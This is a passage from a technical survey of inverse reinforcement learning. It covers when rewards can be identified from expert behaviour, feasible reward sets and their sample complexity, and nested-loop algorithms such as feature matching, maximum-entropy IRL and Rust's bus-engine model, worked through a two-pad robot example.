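$$\log\pi_1(a\mid s)+V_1(s)-\gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1[V_1(s')]=\log\pi_2(a\mid s)+V_2(s)-\gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2[V_2(s')].$$

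This is a system of nk linear equations in 2n unknowns, which are the values of each state to each expert. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves that if the two settings differ enough, either no common reward exists or the two policies determine it up to a constant. The observer must know both discount factors and both sets of transition probabilities.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "differ enough" into a condition that a computer can check. Write $T^i_a$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$ in environment $i$. Two experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

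$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1 .$$

The rank is the number of independent equations. It can never reach 2n, since adding a constant to the reward leaves both policies unchanged.

For the two pads with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0&0.1&0\\0&0.5&0&0.1\\1&-0.5&1&-0.9\\-0.5&1&-0.9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

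The top two rows are for stay and the bottom two are for move. The sum of the top two rows equals the sum of the bottom two, so one equation is redundant. The other three are independent, so the rank is 3, the required 2 × 2 − 1, and the reward is determined up to an added constant. If both experts had a discount factor of 0.5, the rank would be 2.

The extra information comes from differences in behaviour. At γ = 0.9, the operator who likes pad B and the one who likes pad A no longer behave alike (0.711 against 0.525), so a few dozen recorded choices would usually be enough to tell them apart. Discount factors of 0.5 and 0.51 also satisfy the rank condition, but the probabilities are then 0.625 and 0.620, and telling the operators apart would take tens of thousands of choices.

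Checking only whether the rank condition holds is therefore not enough, especially since a small error in an estimated transition matrix can change the rank. Rolland and colleagues use the second-smallest singular value of the system's matrix, which measures how far the system is from losing another independent equation. Their test certifies the rank condition if this value exceeds $\epsilon\sqrt{2k}\,\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$, where ε bounds the error in each transition matrix. For the pads, the test allows ε up to 0.18 with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, but only up to 0.009 with 0.5 and 0.51.

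Rolland and colleagues first tested 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions. The rank was 35 every time, as the theorem requires. They then used a grid of 100 cells where the agent sometimes slips to a random neighbouring cell. Two experts were enough to recover the reward up to a constant, whether they faced different slip rates (20% and 40%) or differed only in their discount factors. When only the discount factor differs, the environment must meet the same requirement that identifies a state-only reward from a single expert, which the robot that works by day and by night would again fail to meet.

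The clock in that example is an exogenous variable, which changes independently of the agent's actions. Weather and market prices are others. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state contains such a variable, no number of experts can determine the reward. Their windy version of the grid has 400 states, one for each combination of cell and wind direction. Observing up to four experts under different wind patterns progressively narrowed down the reward, but adding more experts did not narrow it further.

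The rewards that still fit the four experts nevertheless led to the optimal policy under new wind patterns. Rolland and colleagues show that rewards transfer in this way exactly when observing an expert in the new environment would rule out no more of them. Whether the rewards transfer is often more useful to know than whether the reward is unique. An engineer who wants a robot to cope with a new wind pattern only needs a reward that leads to the right policy there.

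The main risk is that the experts do not share a reward. Suppose an observer records an operator who likes B at γ = 0.5 and an operator who likes A at γ = 0.9, and treats them as one person. The combined data fit the second operator's reward perfectly, because the second operator would behave like the first at γ = 0.5. The rank condition holds and the equations have a solution, but the recovered reward is wrong for the operator who likes B. Rolland and colleagues suggest following a single expert whose environment changes over time. This avoids mixing two people but still assumes that the person's reward stays fixed and that the person adapts to each change.

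### Choosing what the expert faces

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lets the observer design the environments. It assumes that the reward depends only on the state and that the expert never errs, so the observer can use each of the expert's choices to settle one either-or question about the reward.

The observer first finds the state with the highest reward through a knockout tournament. The observer pairs up the states and gives the expert two actions, one that stays in the current state and one that switches to its partner. The expert's choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. A single environment can hold all the pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates. A similar tournament finds the worst state. In each remaining state, the observer then lets the expert choose between staying there forever and taking a gamble that leads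 permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the expert takes the gamble, the observer raises α next time; if not, the observer lowers it. When the expert is indifferent, the state's reward is 1 − α on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best.

The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the desired error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough.

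Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, who devised the method, consider such complete control over the environment unrealistic. They also study an observer who can only choose from a given set of environments, such as mazes with walls in different places. In one of their examples, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. Some of those paths cross a square y, which the agent might also value, and the observer can test this by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when x is 11 steps away and y is only 4, y has a reward too, and the observer can use the distances to estimate how it compares with the reward at x.

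Their algorithm picks the next maze to rule out the largest volume of candidate rewards in the worst case, when the agent's response is the least informative one. To come within a chosen margin of the best possible strategy, it needs only a logarithmic factor more mazes than that strategy. They tested it on 10 × 10 grids with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth 0. With a single maze, the best result from a standard method misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. Using the algorithm to choose a series of mazes was effective at identifying the reward.

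### Restricting the form of the reward

When new environments are hard to get, the analyst can instead narrow the set of possible rewards. The most common way is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, leaving only the weights unknown. For example, if the robot's reward is a weight times the feature "is on pad B", the operator's behaviour at γ = 0.5 implies that the weight is 1.

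Adding a plausible feature can undo this. Suppose the analyst also includes "is heading for pad B". A reward of 1 for being on B and a reward of 0.5 for heading there differ only by shaping, so the analyst cannot separate the two weights using one operator's demonstrations. Features help only if no combination of them equals a shaping term.

Rolland and colleagues extended their rank condition to features and tested it on a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The state consists of the firm's capital and its productivity, which is exogenous because it fluctuates on its own. With 400 states and two experts, the rank was 552, below the required 799. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment. The corresponding matrix had the maximum possible rank, 803, so the data determined the reward exactly, with no free constant.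 But the true reward in this test was built from the same three features. The rank shows that the data can determine the weights, but not that the analyst has chosen the right features.

Another restriction is that the reward stays the same throughout a task that ends at a known time. Suppose the robot's shift has a last step, after which no reward counts. On that step, an operator who likes pad B presses both buttons equally often, which shows that the buttons earn the same reward. One step earlier, the operator heads for B with probability 0.622, which shows that B is worth 1 more than A. An operator who likes pad A would press move 73% of the time on the last step if the robot were on A. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves that this restriction works in any deterministic environment where each state can reach every other and the possible lengths of round trips have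 no common factor, if the task is long enough. It also fails for a robot that alternates between day and night, because all its round trips take an even number of steps.

Real preferences may change during a task. If the reward can change freely at every step, the end of the task no longer helps identify it, and many different sequences of rewards fit the observed behavior. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, choose among these sequences using one of two priors.

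Under the sparsity prior, the reward rarely changes, so the algorithm looks for the explanation with the fewest switches. It works backwards from the end of the task, extending each interval for as long as a single reward can explain the policy and then starting another. This procedure finds the minimum number of switches in polynomial time, although problems of this kind are usually hard.

Under the low-rank prior, the reward at each moment is a mixture of a few unspecified features. A matrix in which each column holds the rewards at one time step therefore has low rank. Minimising the rank directly is difficult, so Shehab and colleagues instead minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is a convex problem.

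One test of the sparsity prior used a 5 × 5 grid over 50 steps, with rewards that switched five times. The algorithm found every switch when given the exact policy, but needed 8 million trajectories to find them all from recordings. With 1 million trajectories it found 3.5 switches on average, and with 200,000 it found only 1.1. It needs so much data because it estimates the action probabilities separately for every cell at every time step. When data are scarce, it returns a reward history with too few switches, which an analyst might easily mistake for evidence of stable preferences.

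To test the low-rank prior, Shehab and colleagues learned rewards from the exact policy on an open grid, then used them on grids with barriers or sticky cells. They scored each resulting policy by the average log-probability it gave to the behaviour of an agent with the true reward, so higher is better.

| Policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky cells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
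| Trained on the low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Copied from the open grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Trained with an earlier method for changing rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Trained with a method that assumes a constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The low-rank reward transferred almost perfectly, but the true reward in this test did consist of two features. On both grids, the method that assumes a constant reward did worse than copying the old policy, so a poorly chosen restriction can be worse than not inferring a reward.

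### Which assumptions suit people and robots

Anchors are easiest to find in markets, where prices are recorded and doing nothing is an option. Even there, the anchor has to be right in every state. An economist studying car ownership might set the reward of having no car to zero, which assumes that being without one is equally good in central Copenhagen and in a village with no bus. If that assumption is false, the estimates of the other rewards will be wrong, as they were when the observer assumed that move earns nothing on pad B.

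State-only rewards fit people less well, because the effort and money people spend depend on their actions. They suit a robot whose task is to arrange objects in a particular way, unless its operator also cares about energy use or jerky movements. Recording the last action as part of the state does not solve this problem. In the two-pad example, "on A after stay" would share a predecessor with "on B after move", but not with "on B after stay" or "on A after move". The states would then form two unlinked groups, so the environment would no longer be decomposable.

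Environments are easier to vary for robots than for people, since an engineer can change the friction of the floor or the weight of a load. Human data often lack such variation, as with the Danish car taxes that Rawat and Rust describe. People's discount factors are also hard to observe. An experimenter can change the effective discount factor by ending sessions at random, because a reward that may never arrive counts for less, but an analyst with old records can't do this.

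People's mistakes may also differ from those the soft-optimal model assumes. Rolland and colleagues show that their results still hold if any strongly convex function replaces entropy, provided the observer knows which one. Habit may be a bigger problem. An operator whose remote control has just been rewired will probably press the old buttons for a while, and an observer who treats those first sessions as optimal behaviour in a new environment will mistake the habit for a preference.

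## Working with the whole set of rewards that fit

An observer who cannot justify any of these assumptions can keep every reward that fits and choose among them later. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) studies the set of these rewards, which later papers call the feasible reward set. It contains every reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, including the true one if the model of the expert is right.

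### The set for the two pads

For an expert who never errs, the earlier condition on rewards becomes an equation once $c(s,a)$ stands for how far each action falls short of the best one:

$$r(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big]-c(s,a),$$

Here $V$ is again any function of the state, and $c$ is zero for the actions the expert uses and zero or more for the others.

An operator who always heads for B leaves two buttons unused, stay on A and move on B. Working out the values of the pads and substituting them gives

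$$r(A,\text{stay})\le\tfrac12\big[r(A,\text{move})+r(B,\text{stay})\big],\qquad r(B,\text{move})\le\tfrac32\,r(B,\text{stay})-\tfrac12\,r(A,\text{move}).$$

The true reward satisfies both, since 0 ≤ 1/2 and 1 ≤ 3/2, and so does the zero reward. A soft-optimal operator who heads for B 62% of the time gives two equations instead:

$$r(A,\text{move})-r(A,\text{stay})=r(B,\text{stay})-r(B,\text{move}),\qquad r(A,\text{move})+r(B,\text{stay})-2\,r(A,\text{stay})=1.$$

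Because these conditions are linear, a linear program can find the smallest and largest value of any weighted sum of the rewards. This makes the set useful even to someone who never picks a single reward function from it. Suppose that every reward lies between −1 and 1, the operator never errs, and the robot is on pad A. An engineer wants to know how much more reward the robot would get by going to B and staying there than by staying on A. With the original wiring, the difference lies between 0 and 4 across the whole set, so going to B is never worse. After someone swaps the buttons, it lies between −4 and 3, so the recordings don't show which choice is better. The engineer can see this before using the robot and can ask the operator what the pads are for.

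### How much data the set requires

The observer usually has to estimate which actions the expert uses and where each action leads, so the set of rewards that fit is also an estimate. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) measure how far this estimated set is from the exact one with the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. The distance between two rewards is their largest difference for any state, action and time step. For rewards between −1 and 1, they prove that small errors in the observer's estimates of the actions and where they lead cause only small errors in the set.

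This guarantee can fail if the observer also restricts the form of the reward. Suppose that the expert's action leads to state X 51% of the time and to Y otherwise, while the alternative leads to each half the time. If the reward depends only on the state, X must be worth at least as much as Y. An observer who estimates 49% instead of 51% would conclude the opposite. If the true reward is 1 for X and −1 for Y, the nearest reward in the estimated set is then at a distance of 1, and the distance would be the same for any estimate below 50%, even 49.9%. If the reward could also depend on the action, a tiny bonus for the expert's action would make up for the error. Metelli and colleagues give similar examples for state-only rewards and for rewards that stay constant over time. If the observer instead requires the expert's action to be better than the alternatives by a fixed margin, as maximum-margin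 methods do, the estimated set can be empty.

Several papers have worked out how many samples are enough. The problem is easiest with a simulator that returns a sample outcome for any state and action. The 2021 paper used one, and required accuracy only for a reference pair of rewards, one from the true set and one from the estimated set. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi did without a simulator in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their algorithm, AceIRL, has to reach each state by acting, and concentrates on the regions that matter to policies that could still be optimal.

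The 2023 paper returned to the simulator but required accuracy for every reward in the set at once, which multiplies the data needed by roughly the number of states. For a single reward, the observer needs only the average value of the next state, which it can estimate from a moderate number of samples. To cover all rewards, the observer needs the whole distribution over next states, because any error in it will make the average wrong for some value function in the set. The paper also proves that no algorithm can avoid this increase on the hardest problems. With 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and an allowed error of 0.1, its lower bound is about 6.8 million samples, even if the observer already knows the expert's policy.

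Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, study both fixed recordings and exploration. They compare true and estimated rewards that share the same $V$ and $c$ by how much the resulting state values differ, averaged over the states that a policy visits. By this measure, an estimated set can be far from the true one even when the error is zero by AceIRL's measure.

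Their algorithm lowers each estimated reward by an amount that reflects its uncertainty, so that with high probability the estimate never exceeds the true reward with the same $V$ and $c$. This matters because training a policy on an estimated reward favors actions whose rewards are overestimated. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the estimate never exceeds the true reward and is close to it along a near-optimal policy, then a policy trained on the estimate does nearly as well as the near-optimal one under the true reward.

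The table lists the bounds for n states, k actions and T steps, with allowed error ε. It leaves out constants and logarithms, and assumes a fixed probability of success. C measures how poorly the recordings cover the states that a chosen policy visits.

| Setting | What must be accurate | Enough data | Proven minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulator, discounted task (2021) | Optimal Q-values, for a reference pair of rewards | γ²nk/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples | – |
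| Exploration (AceIRL, 2022) | Performance of the policy trained on the reward, for a reference pair | T⁵nk/ε² samples | – |
| Simulator (2023) | Every entry of every reward in the set | T³n²k/ε² samples | T³n²k/ε² |
| Fixed recordings (2024) | State values under one chosen policy, for the whole set | T⁴n²C/ε² episodes | T²nC·min(n, k)/ε² |
| Exploration (2024) | State values under every policy, for the whole set | T⁴n²k/ε² episodes | T³nk·min(n, k)/ε² |

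The rows are not directly comparable because each paper's bound guarantees a different kind of accuracy. For example, when AceIRL's bound has to hold for the whole set of rewards, Zhao and colleagues restate it as T⁴n²k/ε² episodes, the same as their own bound.

They conclude that IRL from fixed recordings is "no harder than standard RL" apart from one factor. That factor is about n for the whole set, but only the logarithm of the number of candidates if the observer considers a short list of value functions. This comparison only concerns how hard it is to estimate the set. More data locates the set's boundaries more precisely but does not make the set smaller.

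### Too many states

With 1,000 states instead of 100, the minimum in the example above rises from 6.8 million samples to about 630 million. A robot that steers by camera has far more than 1,000 states. Ordinary reinforcement learning can sometimes handle that many by assuming a linear MDP, in which the reward and the transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features of each state and action. The data needed then grows with the number of features, d, instead of the number of states.

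Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) prove in *Reward Compatibility* that this structure is not enough to make the feasible set efficiently learnable. One reason is that the features describe the environment but do not limit how the expert's choices vary from state to state. A reward is excluded if it makes the expert's choice wrong in even one state that the expert visits, so the observer may have to see the expert act in every such state.

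Their alternative is to give each reward a score:

$$\text{gap}(r)=J^{*}(r)-J^{E}(r),$$

where $J^{*}(r)$ is the best expected return possible under $r$ and $J^{E}(r)$ is the expert's. A reward with a gap of zero is in the feasible set, and a reward with a small gap nearly fits. The gap adds up how far each of the expert's choices falls short of the best one, weighted by how often the expert makes it. A rarely visited state therefore has little effect, and the observer can do without data from it.

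*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) introduced the framework. Its algorithm, CATY-IRL, explores the environment once without any reward. For each reward the user then proposes, it estimates the gap and checks whether it is below a threshold. In a linear MDP, the exploration takes about T⁵d²/ε² samples, regardless of the number of states. The user gets answers about individual rewards instead of a description of the whole set, and each answer requires computing the best return under the proposed reward. Lazzati and colleagues also have a version for fixed recordings, but it works only for small state spaces.

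In the robot example, the operator heads for B 62% of the time and collects 0.622 under the true reward. The best possible return is 1, so the gap is 0.378. If pad A earned 1 and pad B earned 0, the gap would be 0.622. The true reward therefore scores better than its opposite, but the zero reward, with a gap of 0, scores better than both.

Lazzati and colleagues also cover experts whose return is known to fall short of the best by an amount within some range. If the observer knows that this operator loses between 0.3 and 0.4, the zero reward no longer fits, but a reward of 0.6 on A and 0 on B does, because shrinking a reward shrinks its gap in proportion, here to 0.373. So knowing how much an operator loses is not enough to tell which pad the operator prefers.

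### Picking one member

An engineer deploying a robot must choose one policy. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, distinguish three approaches. The engineer can train on any reward that fits, guard against the worst one, or minimise the average loss over all of them. The first is risky, and the second can be overcautious and is generally hard to compute.

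The third is easier than it looks because a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so the policy with the smallest average loss is the best policy for the average reward, or centroid. But the set of rewards is unbounded, so the average depends on which part of the set the engineer considers. Earlier work often took all rewards between −1 and 1, but Lazzati and Metelli show that this favours some expert policies over others before any data are collected. They instead limit the size of the state values and of the differences between actions, which gives every relevant policy equal weight.

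With this choice, the centroid for a soft-optimal expert is $\log\pi$, because the state values range evenly above and below zero and the shaping terms therefore average to zero. For an expert who never errs, the centroid is, up to scale, 1 for the expert's action in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there.

The formula needs no model of the environment and little data. If an expert who never errs visits up to 100 states, and each appears in at least 5% of recordings, about 150 recordings give the exact centroid with 95% probability. For a soft-optimal expert, the number of recordings needed grows with 1/ε² and with the inverse of the smallest action probability.

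But log π is the reward that transferred no better than a clone when the buttons were swapped. A robot that maximises it without an entropy bonus would press move on pad A forever and never reach the charger. Averaging weights an operator who likes A as much as one who likes B, so their preferences between pads cancel out and only the preference for particular buttons remains. When Lazzati and Metelli reversed the direction of the arrow actions in 10 × 10 grids, the resulting policies similarly tended to replay the expert's actions. The centroid is a reasonable choice for someone who has no idea what the expert values, but anyone who knows that B is a charger can do better.

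Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose the smallest reward that fits a soft-optimal expert. They look for the function $f$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\log\pi(a\mid s)+f(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[f(s')]\big)^2\Big],$$

where the outer average is over the states and actions that the expert visits in the long run. The expression in the inner parentheses is then the chosen reward. There is always exactly one minimum. For the robot, it adds 0.2 for being on B and 0.4 for heading there, and subtracts a constant so that the average is zero:

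| Choice | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move | Heads for B after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centroid (log π) | −0.974 | −0.474 | −0.474 | −0.974 | 0.378 |
| Least squares | −0.373 | 0.027 | 0.227 | −0.173 | 0.426 |
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.622 |

The least-squares reward does slightly better than the centroid here because it attributes part of the operator's behaviour to the pad itself. A soft-optimal robot using this reward still goes to the wrong pad more than half the time. The method assumes that small rewards are more plausible than large ones, and it measures size over the states the expert happens to visit. It also requires knowing the discount factor and the entropy weight.

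Belomestny and colleagues prove how quickly the estimate approaches this reward. If the transition probabilities are known and the soft values are smooth functions of an m-dimensional state, the squared error shrinks like $N^{-2\beta/(m+2\beta)}$ for N recorded steps, where β measures smoothness. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can achieve a faster rate in N, even with the shaping term fixed in advance. With β = 2, halving the squared error takes 4 times as much data in 4 dimensions and 16 times as much in 12. They also give a version that estimates the transitions from the recordings. In both versions, the estimate approaches the least-squares reward as the data grows, but that reward is generally not the true one.

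### Demonstrators who are not optimal

People with different skills often record demonstrations of the same task. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) uses imperfect demonstrators to shrink the feasible set of rewards inferred from an optimal one. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) remove the need for an optimal demonstrator. The analyst states how far each person may fall short of the best possible return and keeps only the rewards that satisfy every limit. Each limit is a linear constraint, and adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set.

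Kim and colleagues make the limits comparable by requiring rewards to be non-negative and to add up to one over all states and actions, and by multiplying returns by 1 − γ. On this scale, the robot's true reward is 0.5 for each button on B, and the operator who heads there 62% of the time falls short by 0.094. Under the opposite reward, 0.5 for each button on A, the shortfall is 0.156. A limit of 0.1 therefore keeps the true reward and excludes its opposite. A limit of 0.2 keeps both. A limit of 0.05 excludes both but keeps a constant reward, which fits any behaviour.

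Even with the limit of 0.1, the set still includes a reward that mildly prefers A, giving 0.4 to each button there and 0.1 to each button on B. Kim and colleagues therefore add a rule that picks the reward in the set under which the demonstrators outperform a poor baseline policy by the most. This rule rejects both the constant reward and the preference for A, because the operator spends more time on B than a robot that presses buttons at random. The rule assumes that the demonstrators are better than the baseline.

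Several poor demonstrators can together reveal what a good one would do. Kim and colleagues prove that the set excludes every seriously wrong reward if, for each one, some demonstrator's limit is tight enough to contradict it. They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 teleporting portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the best policy's shortfall under the recovered reward dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a method that fitted one soft-optimal model to all the recordings, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because most of the recorded behaviour ignored most of the portals.

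They also fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic problems. Each of five demonstrators could use only one of five tools and made dummy calls for the rest. With all five, the trained model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time, against an average of 32% for the soft-optimal method.

The limits remain the weak point, because one that is too strict can exclude the true reward, as the limit of 0.05 did for the robot. When the real limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones, then tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. This requires a way to measure performance without the true reward.

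## The nested solver and what it costs

Most IRL algorithms find a single reward by trial and error. An outer loop sets a candidate reward, and an inner loop computes the best policy for it. The outer loop then compares that policy with the recordings, changes the reward, and runs the inner loop again. Each run of the inner loop solves a complete reinforcement learning problem, so the total computation is roughly that of one solution times the number of rewards tried.

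### Matching the expert's feature counts

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the state, each between 0 and 1. For a car, the features might include "in the right lane" and "touching another car". The feature counts of a policy record how often each feature occurs, with later steps discounted:

$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\phi(s_t)\Big],$$

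where φ(s) is the list of features of state s. With weights w, the expected return of a policy is w·μ(π). A learner with the expert's feature counts therefore earns what the expert earns, whatever the true weights are. The algorithm searches for such a learner:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature counts.
2. Find the weight vector, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
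3. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, find the optimal policy for these weights.
5. Compute the feature counts of the new policy, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

Step 2 solves a small quadratic program, the same one that trains a support vector machine (a standard kind of classifier). Step 4 is the inner loop. At the end, the designer can inspect the listed policies and pick one, or mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each run.

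In the robot example, the only feature is "on pad B". The robot starts on A, and under the operator it is on B at each later step with probability 0.622. The discounts for those steps sum to 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1, so the operator's count is 0.622. A robot that presses buttons at random has a lower count, 0.5, so step 2 gives B a weight of 1. The optimal policy for that weight always heads for B and has a count of 1. No weight now makes the operator better than both policies, so the algorithm stops after running the inner loop once. Using the policy that heads for B on 24% of runs and the random one on the rest gives a count of 0.622, and the mixture earns as much as the operator.

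The weight of 1 equals the true reward only by luck, because an operator with a reward of 10 on B would have led to the same weight.

Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of iterations is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{d}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}.$$

The proof shows that until the algorithm stops, each new policy multiplies the distance to the expert's counts by at most $\sqrt{d}/\sqrt{d+(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}$. This factor can be very close to 1. With 64 features, γ = 0.99 and an allowed loss of 1% of the largest possible return, the proof guarantees success only after about 8.6 million iterations.

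In practice the algorithm needs far fewer iterations. Abbeel and Ng recorded two minutes of simulated driving for each of five styles, and 30 iterations were enough to imitate every style. Their theory gives no guarantee about the reward weights, but most of them made sense. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for a careful driver and +0.234 for one who tried to hit as many cars as possible.

### The maximum-entropy gradient

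Many different policies can have the same feature counts. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the one that shows no preference beyond what the counts require. Their model makes the probability of a path proportional to the exponential of its reward. This works well when each action has only one possible outcome, but Gleave and Toyer show that it predicts reckless behaviour when outcomes are random.

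Suppose one button earns 1 for certain, while another earns 10 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing. The path model gives the lucky outcome a weight of $0.01\times e^{10}\approx 220$ and the safe button a weight of $e^{1}\approx 2.7$, so it predicts that people gamble 99% of the time. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fix this by measuring the entropy of each choice given only what the agent knows when making it. The resulting soft-optimal policy depends on the expected rewards, 0.1 for the gamble and 1 for the safe button, and gambles 29% of the time.

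To fit this model, the outer loop looks for the weights θ that make the recorded choices most probable. In the version that Gleave and Toyer derive, a choice at step t counts with weight $\gamma^t$:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

For a soft-optimal policy, $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\theta\cdot\phi(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V_\theta(s')]-V_\theta(s)$. When we add these terms up along a trajectory, the value of every state after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. With a fixed starting state $s_0$, this leaves

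$$L(\theta)=\theta\cdot\mu_E-V_\theta(s_0),$$

where $\mu_E$ is the expert's feature counts. The cancellation assumes that the recorded next states occur as often as the transition probabilities predict, which is only approximately true of a finite set of recordings from a random environment.

The derivative of the first term is $\mu_E$. For the second, differentiating $V=\log\sum_a e^{Q}$ gives an average over the policy's own actions:

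$$\nabla V_\theta(s)=\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\Big(\phi(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\nabla V_\theta(s')\big]\Big).$$

This equation adds up the features of the current state, then those of the next state with a discount, and so on. Its solution at $s_0$ is the feature counts of the soft-optimal policy, so

$$\nabla L(\theta)=\mu_E-\mu(\pi_\theta).$$

If the learner visits pad B less often than the operator does, the weight on B goes up. Once their visit counts match, the weights stop changing.

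The recordings determine $\mu_E$, so it is computed only once. The other term depends on the policy that is soft-optimal for the current weights. That policy changes with the weights, so the inner loop has to solve the soft Bellman equation again before every step of the outer loop.

Ziebart and colleagues compute the learner's counts in two passes. The backward pass applies the soft Bellman equation repeatedly to find the policy. The forward pass follows that policy from the starting state and adds up how often it visits each state. For a robot with two buttons, the two passes need only a few hundred operations over 50 steps, while listing every path would be impractical because there are about $10^{15}$ of them.

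One forward pass gives the derivative for every weight at once, so a reward with 1,000 weights needs no more solutions per step than a reward with one. Estimating the derivatives by changing each weight slightly would require 1,001 solutions per step.

### Dual ascent on one weight

Gleave and Toyer also derive the procedure from a constrained problem, which is to find the policy with the most entropy among those that match the expert's feature counts. The standard approach replaces the constraint with a price θ for each feature:

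$$g(\theta)=\max_{\pi}\Big[H(\pi)+\theta\cdot\big(\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\big)\Big],$$

where H(π) is the policy's total discounted entropy. For fixed prices, this is ordinary soft-optimal planning with reward θ·φ, which is what the inner loop does. The outer loop then raises the price of any feature that the learner visits too rarely and lowers the price of any it visits too often. Optimisers call this alternation dual ascent. Here the outer loop actually moves downhill on g, because the original problem is a maximisation. Since g = −L, it finds the same weights as maximum likelihood.

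For the robot, let the reward be θ on pad B and 0 on pad A. The learner heads for B with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta/2})$, and that is also its count of B. Starting from θ = 0 with a step size of 4, each update adds 4 times the difference between the operator's count and the learner's:

| Updates so far | θ | Learner's count of B | Operator's count minus learner's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.122 |
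| 1 | 0.49 | 0.561 | 0.062 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.591 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.606 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.614 | 0.009 |

Every row requires a full solution of the soft Bellman equation. The error in θ falls by nearly half with each update, so θ takes 11 updates to come within 0.001 of its true value of 1. With a step size of 8, the first update would bring θ to 0.98. With a step size of 20, θ would oscillate around 1 without converging.

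Meanwhile g falls from 1.386, the entropy of a robot that presses buttons at random, to 1.326, the operator's entropy bonus. This is the highest entropy possible for a policy with a count of 0.622.

When the reward is linear in its weights, g is convex, so the outer loop cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global. A neural network reward uses the same kind of gradient but loses this guarantee, though Gleave and Toyer report that it appears to work well in practice.

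Convexity doesn't make the answer unique. Suppose the analyst adds the feature "heading for B", which no recording of this operator can separate from "on B". Starting from zero with a step size of 1, the two weights converge to 0.2 for being on B and 0.4 for heading there. These weights give the least-squares reward from the previous section, which transferred poorly. If the weights had started at their true values, 1 and 0, they would have stayed there. The outer loop returns whichever of the equally good rewards it reaches, and running it for longer doesn't help.

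Stopping the inner loop too early causes a different error. With only one sweep from zero, the inner loop ignores everything after the current step, so the two buttons look equally good on each pad, whatever θ is. The learner's count stays at 0.5, and the outer loop adds 0.49 to θ at every update forever.

### Rust's nested fixed point

Rust (1987), an economist, had built the same two loops more than 20 years earlier. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* is a study of the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month Zurcher could keep a bus's engine or replace it for about $8,000 on average. An old engine costs more to run and may break down, which annoys passengers. Rust had ten years of monthly records for 104 buses and wanted to infer how Zurcher weighed the expense of replacement against the drawbacks of an old engine.

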